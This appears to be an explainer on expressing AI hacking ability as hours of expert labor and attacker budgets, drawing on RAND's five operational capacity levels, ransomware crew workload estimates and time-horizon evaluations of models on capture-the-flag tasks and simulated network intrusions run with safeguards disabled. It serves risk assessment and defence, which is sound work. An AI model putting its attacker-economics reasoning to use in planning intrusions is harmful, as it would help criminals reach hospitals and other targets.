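# Expressing AI hacking ability as hours of expert labor and attack budgets

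## Why hacking ability is expressed in labor and money

Analysts who study the security risks of artificial intelligence sometimes express a model's hacking ability as the hours an expert would need to do what the model did and the money an attacker would have to pay for those hours. This connects two kinds of assessment that use different units. AI companies and government institutes test models on hacking tasks and publish success rates. Security planners rank attackers by the number and skill of the people they can put on one target, how long they can keep at it and how much they can spend.

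The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated network, in every completed run, while a third, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. The network had stronger security controls than one the institute had used in the spring, and nobody had planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. No security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not perform the same way.

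A day later, Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wanted organisations to reassess their resilience. To do that, they need to know which attackers to prepare for. A hospital's security chief, for example, wants to know whether a lone criminal can now do what used to take a gang. The success rate of twelve out of twelve doesn't settle that, because it describes attacks on only one network. The $50 figure doesn't either, though it is easy to misread as the going price of a break-in.

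*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) made this complaint about earlier models. It assessed language models as assistants for cyberattackers and found that they usually complied with requests and were moderately accurate. After accounting for how attackers would actually use the help, it rated the risk as only moderate. The models of early 2025 are long out of date, but the paper's recommendation that evaluations include economic metrics still applies.

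### What the tests consist of

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something a system's owner did not intend, and an exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of it. In a capture-the-flag task, the solver must exploit a vulnerability in a small practice system to reach hidden text, the "flag", which proves the attack worked.

A cyber range is a larger test in which the solver has to complete a sequence of attack steps on a simulated network. The AI Security Institute has described its ranges as starting at initial network access, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

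Models take these tests as agents, which means that software lets them run a command, read the result and choose the next command without a person typing each instruction. They read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, gives an average of four tokens for every three words. Providers generally charge by the token, so a cap on tokens (a token budget) also limits what one attempt can cost. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the cap is 2.5 million tokens (nearly 1.9 million words) for a short task and up to 100 million for a range.

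The human baseline, the time a skilled person needs for the same task, matters most for the conversion. One hour of that person's work is an expert-hour. The institute timed experts on over a third of its short tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

### Why hours and dollars

Evaluators who know how long a task takes human experts can express an AI's score as hours of expert labor. In tests on models released up to February 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the best single run on its company network completed 22 of the 32 steps, equivalent to about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole task. The model therefore completed 69 percent of the steps but only 43 percent of the work as measured in hours. The step count overstated its progress because the ten steps it didn't reach would take an expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with 16 minutes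 for the ones it finished.

Hours are also easy to understand for people who have never seen a capture-the-flag task, especially those who have managed staff. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the group Lyptus Research on models that succeeded half the time at tasks that take experts 3.2 hours, "roughly half a working day" of professional work.

A deeper reason for choosing labor is that expert labor has been in short supply. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, calls the usual assumption of such a shortage "attacker scarcity". A software firm with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert intrusion, even if its defenses are poor, because the experts have more valuable targets. If a model does part of the experts' work, the same number of experts can attack more targets. An estimate of the hours the model replaces is therefore also an estimate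 of how much the shortage has eased.

The hours have to be expert hours, though, as two RAND studies show. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 157 participants, found that almost nobody could complete the harder attack sequences in the eight hours allowed, with or without the AI models of 2025. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then gave the same challenges to newer models working as agents, which solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. An agent therefore replaces the time of someone who could have done the job, rather than eight hours of a novice's time, since most novices would not have finished in eighty.

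Hacking ability is also expressed in money because an operation uses things that nobody measures in hours, such as servers and purchased tools, and because attackers have budgets. The $20 in the RAND test is a running cost, the price of having the model attempt the work, whereas the replacement cost is what an attacker would have paid people to do it. The replacement cost can be large or trivial even when the running cost is very low.

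### RAND's five classes of operation

RAND's scale is the most convenient one for the attacker's side of the comparison because it is already defined in people, time and dollars. It has five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, which RAND drew up to help AI companies protect model weights, the learned numbers that encode what a model can do. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without restrictions or monitoring.

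| Level and RAND's title | People and skill | Duration | Budget for the operation | Prior infrastructure | Prior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: Amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: Professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | None |
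| OC3: Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure | None for outside groups; significant for insiders |
| OC4: Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in a variety of relevant professions, including human intelligence gathering and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure | State resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
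| OC5: Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, in the same range of professions | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure developed over decades | Access developed over decades, plus state resources as in OC4 |

The levels classify operations, not attackers. An operation is all the work one attacker puts into one target. A capable criminal group that launches an untargeted attack across the internet is running an OC2 operation, even if it could run a higher-level one. RAND treats the levels' titles as intuitive examples and follows the definition where the two conflict.

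Each definition sets an upper limit, covering operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the team it describes, and each level includes the capacities of those below it. RAND calls the levels thresholds on a continuum, so a calculation can fall between two of them. The budget grows unevenly, increasing tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5.

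OC3 is the awkward category for counting labor because it combines a ten-person crime group with a single disgruntled employee, who may have hardly any money or help but can already reach the sensitive files. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, which makes sense for a defender choosing what to buy. But the employee qualifies through access, which can't be measured in hours, so only the outside group gives an analyst a team and a budget to compare with.

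RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2024 work from model weights to research know-how. It reproduces the earlier report's five attacker-level definitions unchanged, and adds a catalog of 44 ways to steal such know-how and a new set of protective measures. Both reports match the five attacker levels with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, so an SL3 system is one that can likely thwart OC3 operations.

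### Who needs the answer

AI developers need to express hacking ability in labor and money because their safety policies tie precautions to what a model would let attackers do. According to Irregular, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber capability covers models that can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist complex and stealthy intrusions. That threshold concerns operations, but much of the evidence on whether a model meets it comes from tests on individual tasks.

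The other use concerns the security of the developers' own weights. Suppose a company has protected its weights to SL2, and a model then appears that lets one competent professional do the work of a ten-person crew. More people can now mount something like an OC3 operation against that company without hiring a team. RAND points out that its feasibility scores describe a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success rises when many attackers try.

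The AI Security Institute tracks how quickly AI hacking ability is improving to help governments prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. The institute acknowledges that its results do not show how well a model will perform against defended, real-world systems.

Evaluators lack a way to reconcile findings about which attackers gain most from AI. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, AI access raised novices' completion rate on the easiest challenge by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5, though the study's estimates were generally not statistically significant. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports the security company CrowdStrike's judgment that moderately resourced groups stand to benefit most, because they know enough to check a model's output and previously lacked the resources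 for more ambitious work. Both findings could be right, but there is no obvious way to put them on one scale, because one is a difference in completion rates on a practice challenge and the other is an expert opinion about criminal groups and states.

### From a test result to an attacker level

No agreed standard exists for converting test results into attacker levels. Aguirre and colleagues ask researchers to standardise their benchmarks for measuring how much AI helps attackers, which suggests that no standard is in place yet. The thresholds that would rely on such a conversion are also unsettled. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls it "inherently difficult" to say when cyber capabilities pose an extreme risk, partly because capabilities that are advanced today may become routine defensive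 practice. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which are models of linked probabilities, to make such decisions under uncertainty.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses RAND's levels, with scenarios from OC1 phishing to OC5 espionage, but its results are multipliers on expected harm. The AI of the time raised the risk most in the phishing scenario and lowered it in the espionage one, where AI tools were assumed to mislead skilled operators or slow them down. A planner can use such a multiplier but cannot derive a headcount or a budget from it.

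The term "time horizon" also causes confusion because it has different meanings. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts attackers into tiers by time horizon, from under 24 hours to six months or more, using the term for the calendar time an attacker spends on a goal, including preparation. In AI testing, a time horizon is the length of task, in expert-hours, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50 or 80 percent. A six-month horizon in the first sense therefore can't be compared directly with a six-hour horizon in the second.

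An analyst who wants to make the conversion anyway can do it in five steps:

1. Size the target. Pick an attacker level and work out how many hours of labor an operation at that level contains.
2. Measure the tasks. Find or estimate a human baseline for each task in the test.
3. Count the replaced hours. Add up the baselines for the work the model can do, then subtract supervision time, the hours people still spend directing it, checking its claims and repairing its failures.
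4. Price them. Multiply the replaced hours by what skilled people cost, and record separately what it cost to run the model, failed attempts included.
5. Compare. Set the hours and the dollars beside the attacker level's people, duration and budget, and then look at the columns for infrastructure and access, which neither figure covers.

Suppose a model completes the entire 14-hour company network with two hours of human supervision, and an expert costs $100 an hour (the supervision time and hourly rate are invented for this example). The replaced labor is 12 hours and the replacement cost is $1,200, which is more than the entire OC1 budget. But the exercise began with the attacker inside the network and no one defending it, so the 14 hours exclude the work of getting in and staying unnoticed, and the result doesn't show that the model has outgrown OC1.

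## Working out how much labor an attacker level stands for

An analyst can convert each of RAND's operational capacity (OC) levels into an amount of labor by multiplying the number of people by the time they work. RAND states most durations only in words such as "several months", so the analyst has to choose numbers for them. The table uses five days for OC1, four weeks for OC2, four months for OC3, one year for OC4 and three years for OC5, with 160 working hours per month. In the ranges, "several" means three to six and "years" means two to five.

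| Level | People and time | Person-hours | Range | Budget per hour | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 person, 5 days | 40 | 24–48 | $25 | $21–$42 |
| OC2 | 1 person, 4 weeks | 160 | 120–240 | $62 | $42–$83 |
| OC3 | 10 people, 4 months | 6,400 | 4,800–9,600 | $156 | $104–$208 |
| OC4 | 100 people, 1 year | 192,000 | – | $52 | – |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, 3 years | 5.8 million | 3.8–9.6 million | $174 | $104–$260 |

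These hours are upper limits because RAND defines each level that way. A 1,000-hour operation exceeds OC2's limit and so falls under OC3, although it uses less than a sixth of OC3's hours.

The meaning of "several" matters little, because it changes the hours by a factor of two, while the gap between the longest OC2 operation and the shortest OC3 one is twentyfold. The assumption that everyone works full time matters more. RAND doesn't say that the 100 people in an OC4 operation do nothing else all year, and if each spent a quarter of their time on it, the total would drop to 48,000 hours.

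The headcounts are round numbers too, and other classifications use different ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* has tiers of two to four people, 12 to 30, 30 to 100, and 100 or more, so RAND's ten-person crew falls between the first two. Twelve to 30 people working for four months would supply 7,680 to 19,200 hours. The security company Trend Micro counts criminal businesses with six to 49 staff as medium-sized, and finds that most are smaller, with yearly revenue of no more than $500,000. Most criminal groups therefore couldn't spend $1 million, or even half that, on one operation. Both classifications describe whole organisations, though, whereas RAND's ten people are the team for a single operation.

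For states, the totals can be checked against what is known about their workforces. According to the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce, the most capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. At full staffing, 100 such operations would occupy 10,000 people and cost up to $1 billion. RAND's 2024 report cites at least $3.7 billion for US military cyber operations in 2020 and a remark by the FBI's director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. It is therefore at least feasible for such countries to field 100 teams of the size RAND gives for OC4.

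Only some of the person-hours are expert hacking, since the OC4 and OC5 teams also include people who recruit informants or break into buildings. RAND doesn't say how many of the 100 or the 1,000 people are hackers. A model that did all the hacking in an OC4 operation would therefore replace fewer than 192,000 hours, but how many fewer is unknown.

### Why hours and budgets disagree

Dividing each budget by its hours gives an implied hourly rate, which rises from OC1 to OC3. At OC4 the rate falls to a third, because the hours grow thirtyfold while the budget grows only tenfold. It then more than triples at OC5, where the hours grow thirtyfold again but the budget grows a hundredfold. The dip at OC4 remains under any reasonable reading of "several months", since an OC3 operation would have to last a full year for its rate to fall to OC4's $52.

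No single wage converts the staffing column into the budget column. For example, if a model replaced 100,000 hours of work worth $150 an hour, that would be about half the hours in an OC4 operation, but the work would be worth $15 million, or one and a half times an OC4 budget.

RAND doesn't say whether the budgets include wages. The definitions refer to a "total budget", which suggests that they do. But the money is for "the specific operation", and an intelligence agency pays its officers whether or not a particular operation goes ahead, so the budget may exclude their wages. RAND also notes that the marginal cost of an attack is much lower than the full cost for states, because they already have the capabilities. That refers to tools and infrastructure rather than payroll, so it doesn't settle the question.

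If the budget includes wages, whether it covers the staff depends on where they live. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by SaferAI, uses a salary of about $30,000 a year for a Russian cyber expert. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses $500,000, presumably per year, for Google's security staff. An OC4 team would cost $3 million at the lower salary and $50 million at the higher one, against a budget of $10 million. Every level could afford its staff at $30,000 each, but none could at $500,000. OC4 could pay at most $100,000 per person, which would leave nothing for servers, tools or travel.

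If the budget excludes wages, labor is an additional cost, and the full cost of the OC4 operation is $13 million or $60 million. The implied rates are then non-wage spending per hour of labor. The dip at OC4 no longer looks odd, because a state that already owns vast infrastructure might well need to buy less per hour than a crime group does.

If the budget includes wages, an analyst can price the replaced hours and compare the total with the budget. If it excludes wages, hours should be compared only with hours, and the budget only with what the attacker would buy, such as computing time for the model. At $100 each, the 12 replaced hours in the earlier example cost $1,200, which is more than the entire OC1 budget. That comparison is a mistake if the budget excludes wages, and the 12 hours should instead be compared with OC1's 40. Until RAND clarifies the point, it is safest to treat hours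 as the main measure of labor and to state beside any dollar figure whether the budget is assumed to include wages.

### Estimating a state operation from the bottom up

The levels come from expert judgment about what attackers can muster. Another way to size them is to add up the work in real operations. *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats* (2023), a study from the ERA research fellowship, tried this for state-linked groups that run long campaigns, in order to get a workload that could be divided among many fast AI agents.

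Its main case is SolarWinds, an espionage operation attributed to the Russian state. The attackers hid malicious code in a software company's product updates, and through them reached US government departments. The study's estimate is a single multiplication:

200 people × 40 hours a week × 8 weeks = 64,000 hours

That is ten times the OC3 figure and a third of the OC4 one, but the inputs are weak. Technology executives told a Senate hearing that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the hack, but they represented companies that the hackers had breached and had a reason to exaggerate, since a breach is less embarrassing if the attacker was large. The study cut the number to 200 to allow for this. According to a footnote, the choice has no further justification, since the aim was only an order of magnitude. The eight weeks are also a guess. The operation lasted 14 months, and the study reasonably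 assumed that not everyone worked on it throughout.

The total varies widely with the inputs chosen. With the executives' 1,000 engineers working for eight weeks, it is 320,000 hours. With 200 people for all 14 months it is 448,000, and with 1,000 people for 14 months it is 2.24 million, nearly 12 times the OC4 figure. The same operation can fall below OC4's ceiling or far above it, depending on the headcount, which nobody outside the operation knows.

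The study's working number is a floor of 10,000 hours, not 64,000, for attacks on high-value targets such as government departments, although its conclusion puts the floor at "tens of thousands". Ten thousand hours is 100 people working for two and a half weeks, or ten people working for a little over six months.

Two more estimates support the floor, and the first is for infrastructure. A large state group may control 1,000 servers around the world, and the author's intuition is that acquiring them takes at least 10,000 hours. Even if that is right, those hours don't belong in a comparison with OC4, because RAND's definition assumes that the infrastructure already exists and a group can reuse its servers against many targets.

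The other estimate is for Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear program, which by one account would have taken ten skilled engineers two to three years to write. The study puts this at 1,000 to tens of thousands of hours. But ten engineers each working 160 hours a month for that long would spend 38,400 to 57,600 hours on the code alone, far above the study's lower bound.

A commenter on the study objected that the output of human teams varies enormously, and suspected that 10,000 hours was on the high side. The author agreed that output varies, and said an outstanding team might need only thousands of hours, or even hundreds, though hundreds seemed implausible, while a poor team might need hundreds of thousands. Given that range, 10,000 is a convenient round number rather than a true minimum.

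Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, provide a better-grounded check. They asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 notorious attacks, including SolarWinds and Stuxnet. The experts estimated the days of effort each phase would take a specialist of median skill at Google, working without AI. Two experts made estimates for each of seven attacks. For each of the other six, one expert made the estimate and a second commented on it.

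The published results are average costs per phase, but they allow an estimate for SolarWinds. The final phase, in which attackers do what they broke in to do, averages $525,000 across the case studies and $16,500 without SolarWinds. If the averages cover all 13 attacks, SolarWinds accounts for about $6.6 million of work in that phase, or roughly 25,000 hours at $500,000 a year. If they cover only the five attacks where the phase was a bottleneck, the figures are $2.6 million and 10,000 hours. The averages more likely cover all 13, because the percentages published beside the dollar amounts add up to about 100. Either way, the 64,000 hours look high, but not wildly high, and the 10,000-hour floor holds for this one case.

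It doesn't hold for the others. If the dollar figures are averages over all 13 attacks, the phases sum to about $837,000 per attack, or 3,200 hours. Leaving SolarWinds out of the final phase lowers that to about 1,300 hours, a fifth of an OC3 operation. Building the attack tools averages $206,700 per attack. Even if Stuxnet accounted for that phase's entire cost across the 13 attacks, the Google experts gave it at most 10,300 hours, about a quarter of the lowest figure from the ten-engineer account.

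Hindsight probably explains much of the difference. The experts had detailed descriptions of what the attackers did and achieved in each phase, so they were estimating the labor needed to repeat a known attack. The original attackers also had to find out what would work, and presumably spent time on approaches that failed. The Google figures are best treated as low estimates of the labor in a famous attack, and RAND's levels as high ones.

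### Estimating a ransomware crew's workload

More evidence is available on criminal groups because they attack far more often. SaferAI's study includes a worked example of an OC3 ransomware crew with ten members and resources of about $1 million. The crew breaks into firms with 75 to 250 employees, steals their data, encrypts their systems and demands payment. It uses ransomware supplied by a larger criminal group, which takes a share of the ransoms.

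SaferAI judged that a completed attack on such a firm takes about ten person-days, or 80 hours. Most attempts end sooner. It assumed that half fail after one day of effort and a quarter fail after five, while the remaining quarter take the full ten days and may succeed:

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 person-days, or 34 hours per attempt

SaferAI then rounded this up to five days. With six members working on attacks and four maintaining tools and infrastructure, the crew could make six attempts a week. SaferAI halved that to three, or about 150 a year, because it judged that ten people would struggle to manage six and would often be waiting for each other.

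These numbers are reasoned guesses, and the study compares them with two other estimates. Records of successful attacks suggest three or four per person per year, which implies 350 attempts a year by the crew at a success rate of about 10 percent. A crew that wanted one paid ransom a month to keep its members motivated would need 400. SaferAI settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. It warned that its capacity estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three and advised against using the study's exact numbers for decisions.

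The crew's finances offer another way to check whether 150 attempts a year is plausible. About a tenth of attempts succeed technically and about 30 percent of those victims pay, so 150 attempts produce four or five ransoms. At $100,000 each, the crew takes in around $450,000 a year. SaferAI cites an estimate that ransomware groups spend at least $100,000 a month, which is more than this crew earns, but it doubts that the figure fits a crew of this kind. Ten people on $30,000 a year would cost $300,000, which 150 attempts would just about support. If the crew costs more than that, it must make more attempts, and each one must take less labor.

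The number of hours an attack takes also depends on which hours are counted. The ten members work a combined 19,200 hours a year, but only about 5,100 of those go directly into attempts (150 × 34). Dividing the first total by the crew's results gives a figure nearly four times as high as dividing the second.

| Unit | Hands-on hours | Hours of all staff time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, on average | 34 | 128 |
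| One successful break-in, failed attempts included | 340 | 1,280 |
| One paid ransom, failures and refusals included | 1,130 | 4,270 |

The table omits the 80 hours for a completed attack because that figure excludes work on attacks that were never completed. It is still the right figure for the work in a single completed attack, though it may be a little high. SaferAI cites a finding that ransomware attackers spent less than 24 hours on average inside a victim's network in 2023, down from four and a half days the year before. But that excludes the time they spend choosing victims beforehand and negotiating afterwards.

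### How OC3 can mean both 80 hours and 6,400

A completed attack by SaferAI's OC3 crew takes 80 hours of labor, while RAND's definition of an OC3 operation allows 6,400. The figures are compatible because the first is for a routine job and the second is the most that such a group would commit to one target. SaferAI applies the level to the attacker, defining an OC3 actor as one whose operations reach OC3 *at most*, whereas RAND applies it to the operation and puts even a capable group's lower-priority attacks in OC2. An 80-hour attack falls between OC1's 40 hours and OC2's 160.

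SaferAI's OC3 label still fits the crew's skills and infrastructure, even when the hours the crew spends on a typical victim don't match that level. SaferAI chose OC3 partly because encrypting a firm's systems as well as stealing its data takes a wider mix of skills, and one person often doesn't have them all.

Crews have a good reason to stay well below the ceiling. Spending 6,400 hours on one target means taking all ten members off other work for four months. On SaferAI's numbers, they would give up 50 other attempts, which would have brought in one or two ransoms totaling about $150,000. A medium-sized manufacturer isn't worth that when the average ransom is $100,000 and most victims refuse to pay. A large company or the weights of a leading AI model might be.

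Which figure to use therefore depends on what the analyst wants to know:

- Could one person with a model carry out an attack that used to take a crew? Use the 80 hours of a completed attack.
- How many more attacks could an existing crew make? Use the 34 hours of an average attempt, since a model would be doing the work on the failures as well. If the model also takes over tool-building and administration, use 128.
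- Is a well-protected target now within reach of attackers who couldn't have managed it before? Use RAND's ceiling of 6,400 hours, with the range of 4,800 to 9,600, because a determined group may spend that much on it.
- How much of a state operation could a model take over? Use 192,000 hours as the upper figure and 10,000 as a rough lower one, and report the result against both. A model that replaces 20,000 hours has done about a tenth of the work in one case and all of it in the other.

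A model that replaces 60 hours of expert work does three-quarters of the labor in a typical ransomware attack that a hospital might face, but less than 1 percent of the labor in an OC3 operation to steal an AI company's model weights.

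## Measuring hacking tasks in hours of expert time

To express a model's hacking ability in hours of labor, an analyst has to know how long an expert would need for the tasks the model solved. Evaluators usually summarize this as one figure per model, the time horizon. METR, a research nonprofit, published the method in March 2025 for software engineering, and others have since applied it to hacking. Most hour figures for AI hacking come from these studies, so any error in the figures carries over into the labor estimate.

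### How a time horizon is calculated

According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR started with 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the answer, so people and models take the same test.

METR then timed software engineers on the tasks, typically with about four attempts at each. It excluded failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average does. For 29 percent of the tasks, it had no valid timing, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used a time supplied by an expert.

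Next, the model attempts every task several times, and the scoring program records only success or failure. The model's time isn't counted, so a model that needs three days for a one-hour task gets the same credit as one that needs three minutes.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. Models tend to succeed at tasks that people finish quickly and to fail at tasks that take people a long time, and METR assumes that the success rate falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

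P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon and *b* is the slope. When *t* = *h*, the ratio is 1, so the probability of success is one half for any slope. With a large *b*, the model almost always succeeds at tasks just below its horizon and almost always fails at tasks just above it, while with a small *b* the probability falls gradually, so the model sometimes fails at short tasks and sometimes succeeds at very long ones. A statistical program finds the *h* and *b* that best match the recorded successes and failures.

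For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, METR's estimates were 394 minutes at 50 percent and 55 minutes at 80 percent. Those two figures are enough to recover the slope. A success rate of 80 percent requires (t/h)^b to equal 0.25, so:

(55/394)^b = 0.25, which gives b ≈ 0.7

A success rate of 95 percent requires (t/h)^b to equal 1/19, so:

t = 394 × (1/19)^(1/0.7) ≈ 6 minutes

GPT-5.2 therefore has a horizon of six and a half hours or six minutes, depending on how often it has to succeed. The horizon of the earlier GPT-5 also varies widely. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's results for that model as 137 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent, which imply a slope of about 0.8 and a 95 percent horizon of just under four minutes.

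The reliability an attacker needs depends on the consequences of failure. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing, so the 50 percent horizon, or one with an even lower threshold, applies. An intruder whose first mistake sets off an alarm needs a success rate closer to 95 percent.

### Where the curve is least reliable

The formula yields a chance of success for any task length, including lengths nobody has tested. For GPT-5.2, it implies a one-in-five chance of completing a 47-hour task, although the longest task in METR's suite at the time took about 30 hours.

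There is also a problem with short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Under METR's formula, GPT-5.2's success rate should drop from 98 to 86 percent over that range, but if the tasks are about equally hard, it should barely change. The 6-minute figure for 95 percent reliability falls within this range, so it is best read as "somewhere under half an hour".

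The flat stretch also means that equal multiples of the horizon are not equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian point out that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They studied software tasks, and it isn't known whether hacking tasks have a similar stretch, or where it would be.

They also found that repeated runs agree with each other more than the formula implies. If success depended only on task length, about 60 percent of the sets of repeated runs by one model on one task should have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83 percent. An 80 percent horizon is therefore closer to "the model can do about four in five tasks of this length" than to "the model has a four-in-five chance at each task". An attacker who tries again after a failure gains less than the formula suggests,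 because often the model can't do the task at all.

### The first attempt at a hacking horizon

Sean Peters, a software engineer, first applied METR's method to hacking in a research note of July 2025, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. He paid for it himself and said its main purpose was his own learning. He put together 552 tasks from five collections. Two of the collections tested commands that an expert would type in seconds or a few minutes. The other three came from capture-the-flag competitions, one for school students, one for university students and one for international experts. The hardest task took 25 hours.

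The best models of mid-2025 had a 50 percent horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every five months. METR's software horizon at the time was around an hour. Peters suggested that part of this gap was real, since hacking involves long stretches of trial and error in which one wrong step can ruin an attempt without showing why. But he thought a large part of the gap might come from the human times, which he had based on the results of elite competition teams. Those teams are probably much faster than the professional developers METR hired.

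The 6-minute figure is also rough for other reasons. Each model attempted each task only once. A small model, o4-mini, came out slightly ahead of OpenAI's larger o3, which Peters attributed to noise. Few tasks were longer than about ten minutes, so a few lucky solves could substantially change the estimate for a strong model. Peters also found models looking up published solutions on the web, and restricted their network access to stop it.

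In an update that November, Peters added that all of his longer tasks came from competitions, which cover only a small part of real offensive work. He and Jack Payne planned a larger study with real software vulnerabilities, three to five runs per task and time estimates from a paid security professional.

### The Lyptus Research study

Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit that grew out of this work, published the larger study in 2026. In *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters says the study was based on work with ten professional security practitioners. According to a summary of Import AI, it drew on seven benchmarks, the five Peters had used and two built around real vulnerabilities. The ten professionals calibrated the time estimates for 291 tasks.

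GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, two models from early 2026, reached 50 percent horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months for the period since 2019 and 5.7 months for models released since 2024. Models that anyone can download trailed the best commercial ones by about 5.7 months.

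The 3.1-hour horizon depended heavily on the token budget. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million on the same tasks, its horizon rose to 10.5 hours. A horizon quoted without its token budget is therefore hard to interpret. A larger budget also costs the attacker more.

But the larger token budget may not explain the whole increase. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed. The model therefore got a second attempt at those tasks as well as a bigger budget, and it kept its earlier passes. In the extreme case where attempts are independent, a model with a 29 percent chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in two attempts about half the time. With a slope of 0.7, borrowed from METR's software results, the formula gives a 29 percent chance for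 tasks three and a half times as long as the 50 percent horizon. The second attempt alone would then raise the horizon from 3.1 hours to nearly 11.

The true effect is surely smaller, because repeated runs on the same task tend to end the same way. Still, the 10.5-hour figure combines the effects of more tokens and another try, and separating them would require rerunning the failed tasks at two million tokens.

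### The AI Security Institute's horizon

The AI Security Institute calculates a horizon from its "narrow suite" of self-contained tasks, which test skills such as reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without seeing its source code) and web exploitation. Its July 2026 comparison of models used 70 of these tasks, ranging from ones for a technically minded beginner to ones that need deep security expertise.

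The AI Security Institute reports the 80 percent horizon, with at most 2.5 million tokens per task, and on this measure Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. That estimate is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two models tested later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than expected from either trend. When the institute published these results in May, it said it couldn't tell whether the two were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

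| Study | Source of the human times | Limit on each attempt | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Winning teams' times for 40 expert competition tasks; estimates for the rest, mostly AI-assisted | 15 or 25 actions on competition tasks | 6 minutes at 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 2 million tokens | 3.1 hours at 50% (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 5.7 months since 2024 |
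| AI Security Institute, May 2026 | Timings for over a third of tasks; experts' estimates for the rest | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024, then exceeded |

The last two horizons use different success rates: 50 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex's 3.1 hours and 80 percent for Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. With the borrowed slope of 0.7, an 80 percent horizon is about a seventh of the 50 percent one, so the 3.1 hours correspond to about 26 minutes at 80 percent. Sonnet 4.5 came out roughly four months earlier, and four months of growth at the institute's rate would raise its 16 minutes to just under 30. The two studies therefore agree quite well, though the agreement depends on the slope. If the slope for hacking tasks were 1, the 3.1 hours would correspond to 46 minutes.

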